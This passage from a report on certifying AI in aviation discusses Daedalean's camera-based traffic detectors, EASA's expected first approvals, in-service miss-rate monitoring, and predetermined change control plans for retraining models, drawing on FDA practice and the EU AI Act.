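The closest thing to a precedent is Daedalean's system for detecting other aircraft in camera images, which has a version for aeroplanes (PilotEye) and one for helicopters (Ailumina Vista). Daedalean sought level C approval for both, with the FAA and EASA each validating the other's work, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). Its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate for PilotEye in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Such a certificate approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025) reports that Daedalean also applied to EASA for approval of Ailumina Vista on small helicopters.

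In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. According to a background note to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an unnamed AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026 and that its safety would be assessed continuously in service. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a runway overrun alerting system to be certified first, followed by traffic detection.

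None of these accounts reports that a certificate was issued, so the approval remains unconfirmed. Anyone who wants to cite it as a precedent should first find its entry in EASA's or the FAA's list of supplemental type certificates. During the project, Destinus, a European developer of flight technologies, agreed to buy Daedalean and expected to complete the purchase by the end of 2025, according to Vertical. The holder of an approval needs the training data and the expertise for as long as the aircraft fly, so an assessor should check that both will remain available after a sale.

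CAPA's note doesn't describe the continuous safety assessment, but one useful measurement would be how often the detector misses aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, as many do. After each flight, software could list the broadcasting aircraft that were within the camera's range and view, then count how many the detector missed. If it missed 50 of 1,000, its miss rate for such aircraft would be 5%. This is a better check than the runway model has, because that model is checked against a database that may be out of date. But pilots would benefit most from the detection of gliders, drones and birds that broadcast nothing, and this measurement provides little information about those.

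### Plans agreed in advance

If every update needs full approval, a known weakness may stay in service for months. For medical devices, a 2022 US law can shorten this delay by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process.

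A plan for the invented fleet might permit retraining on more images of conditions already in the ODD, if the architecture and monitor stay the same. The holder and EASA would agree, before seeing any results, that the new model must be no worse in any listed condition. The plan would cover adding images of concrete runways in low sun, but not the crossbar update, because that extends the ODD.

The main argument for such plans is that they could bring a retrained model into service sooner. In the earlier example, retraining would prevent 14 cases of wrong guidance a year, so introducing the model four months earlier would prevent about five. Setting the criteria in advance also makes it harder to excuse a poor result, and EASA's specialists could examine the method carefully once instead of repeating similar reviews.

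The argument against a plan is that, if testing causes most of the delay, the plan saves little time unless it also weakens the tests. As calculated earlier, a loss of only 0.02 percentage points on all other approaches would cancel the benefit of that retraining, and the fleet needs 75 days to collect enough approaches to rule out such a loss.

Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a plan lets the error rate rise by up to 5% of its current value in each update, to allow for measurement noise. After ten updates, the rate could be 63% higher even though every version passed. The plan should therefore compare each new model with the version that EASA originally approved, limit the number of updates before a full review, and require fresh test data for each update.

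A hospital can often stop using a device after a bad update and have staff do the task themselves, but a faulty model in aviation could be guiding several aircraft on final approach at once. This difference matters most for systems that control the aircraft. It matters less for the invented fleet, whose crews can land by eye, provided the records show that they ignore bad guidance.

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider determined in advance don't count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale. But Article 108 doesn't bring Section 5 of Chapter III, which contains Article 43, into the aviation rules. EASA would therefore have to introduce plans for such changes itself.

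An approved design organisation and EASA could agree in advance which kinds of retraining count as minor changes and what evidence each requires. They could start without new legislation, because these organisations already approve minor changes under procedures that EASA has accepted. The first retraining should still go through the full process as a major change. The organisation could then use the results to check whether the proposed tests would have caught a bad model, by deliberately training a few slightly worse versions and running the same tests on them. If any of those versions passed, the plan wouldn't be ready to use.
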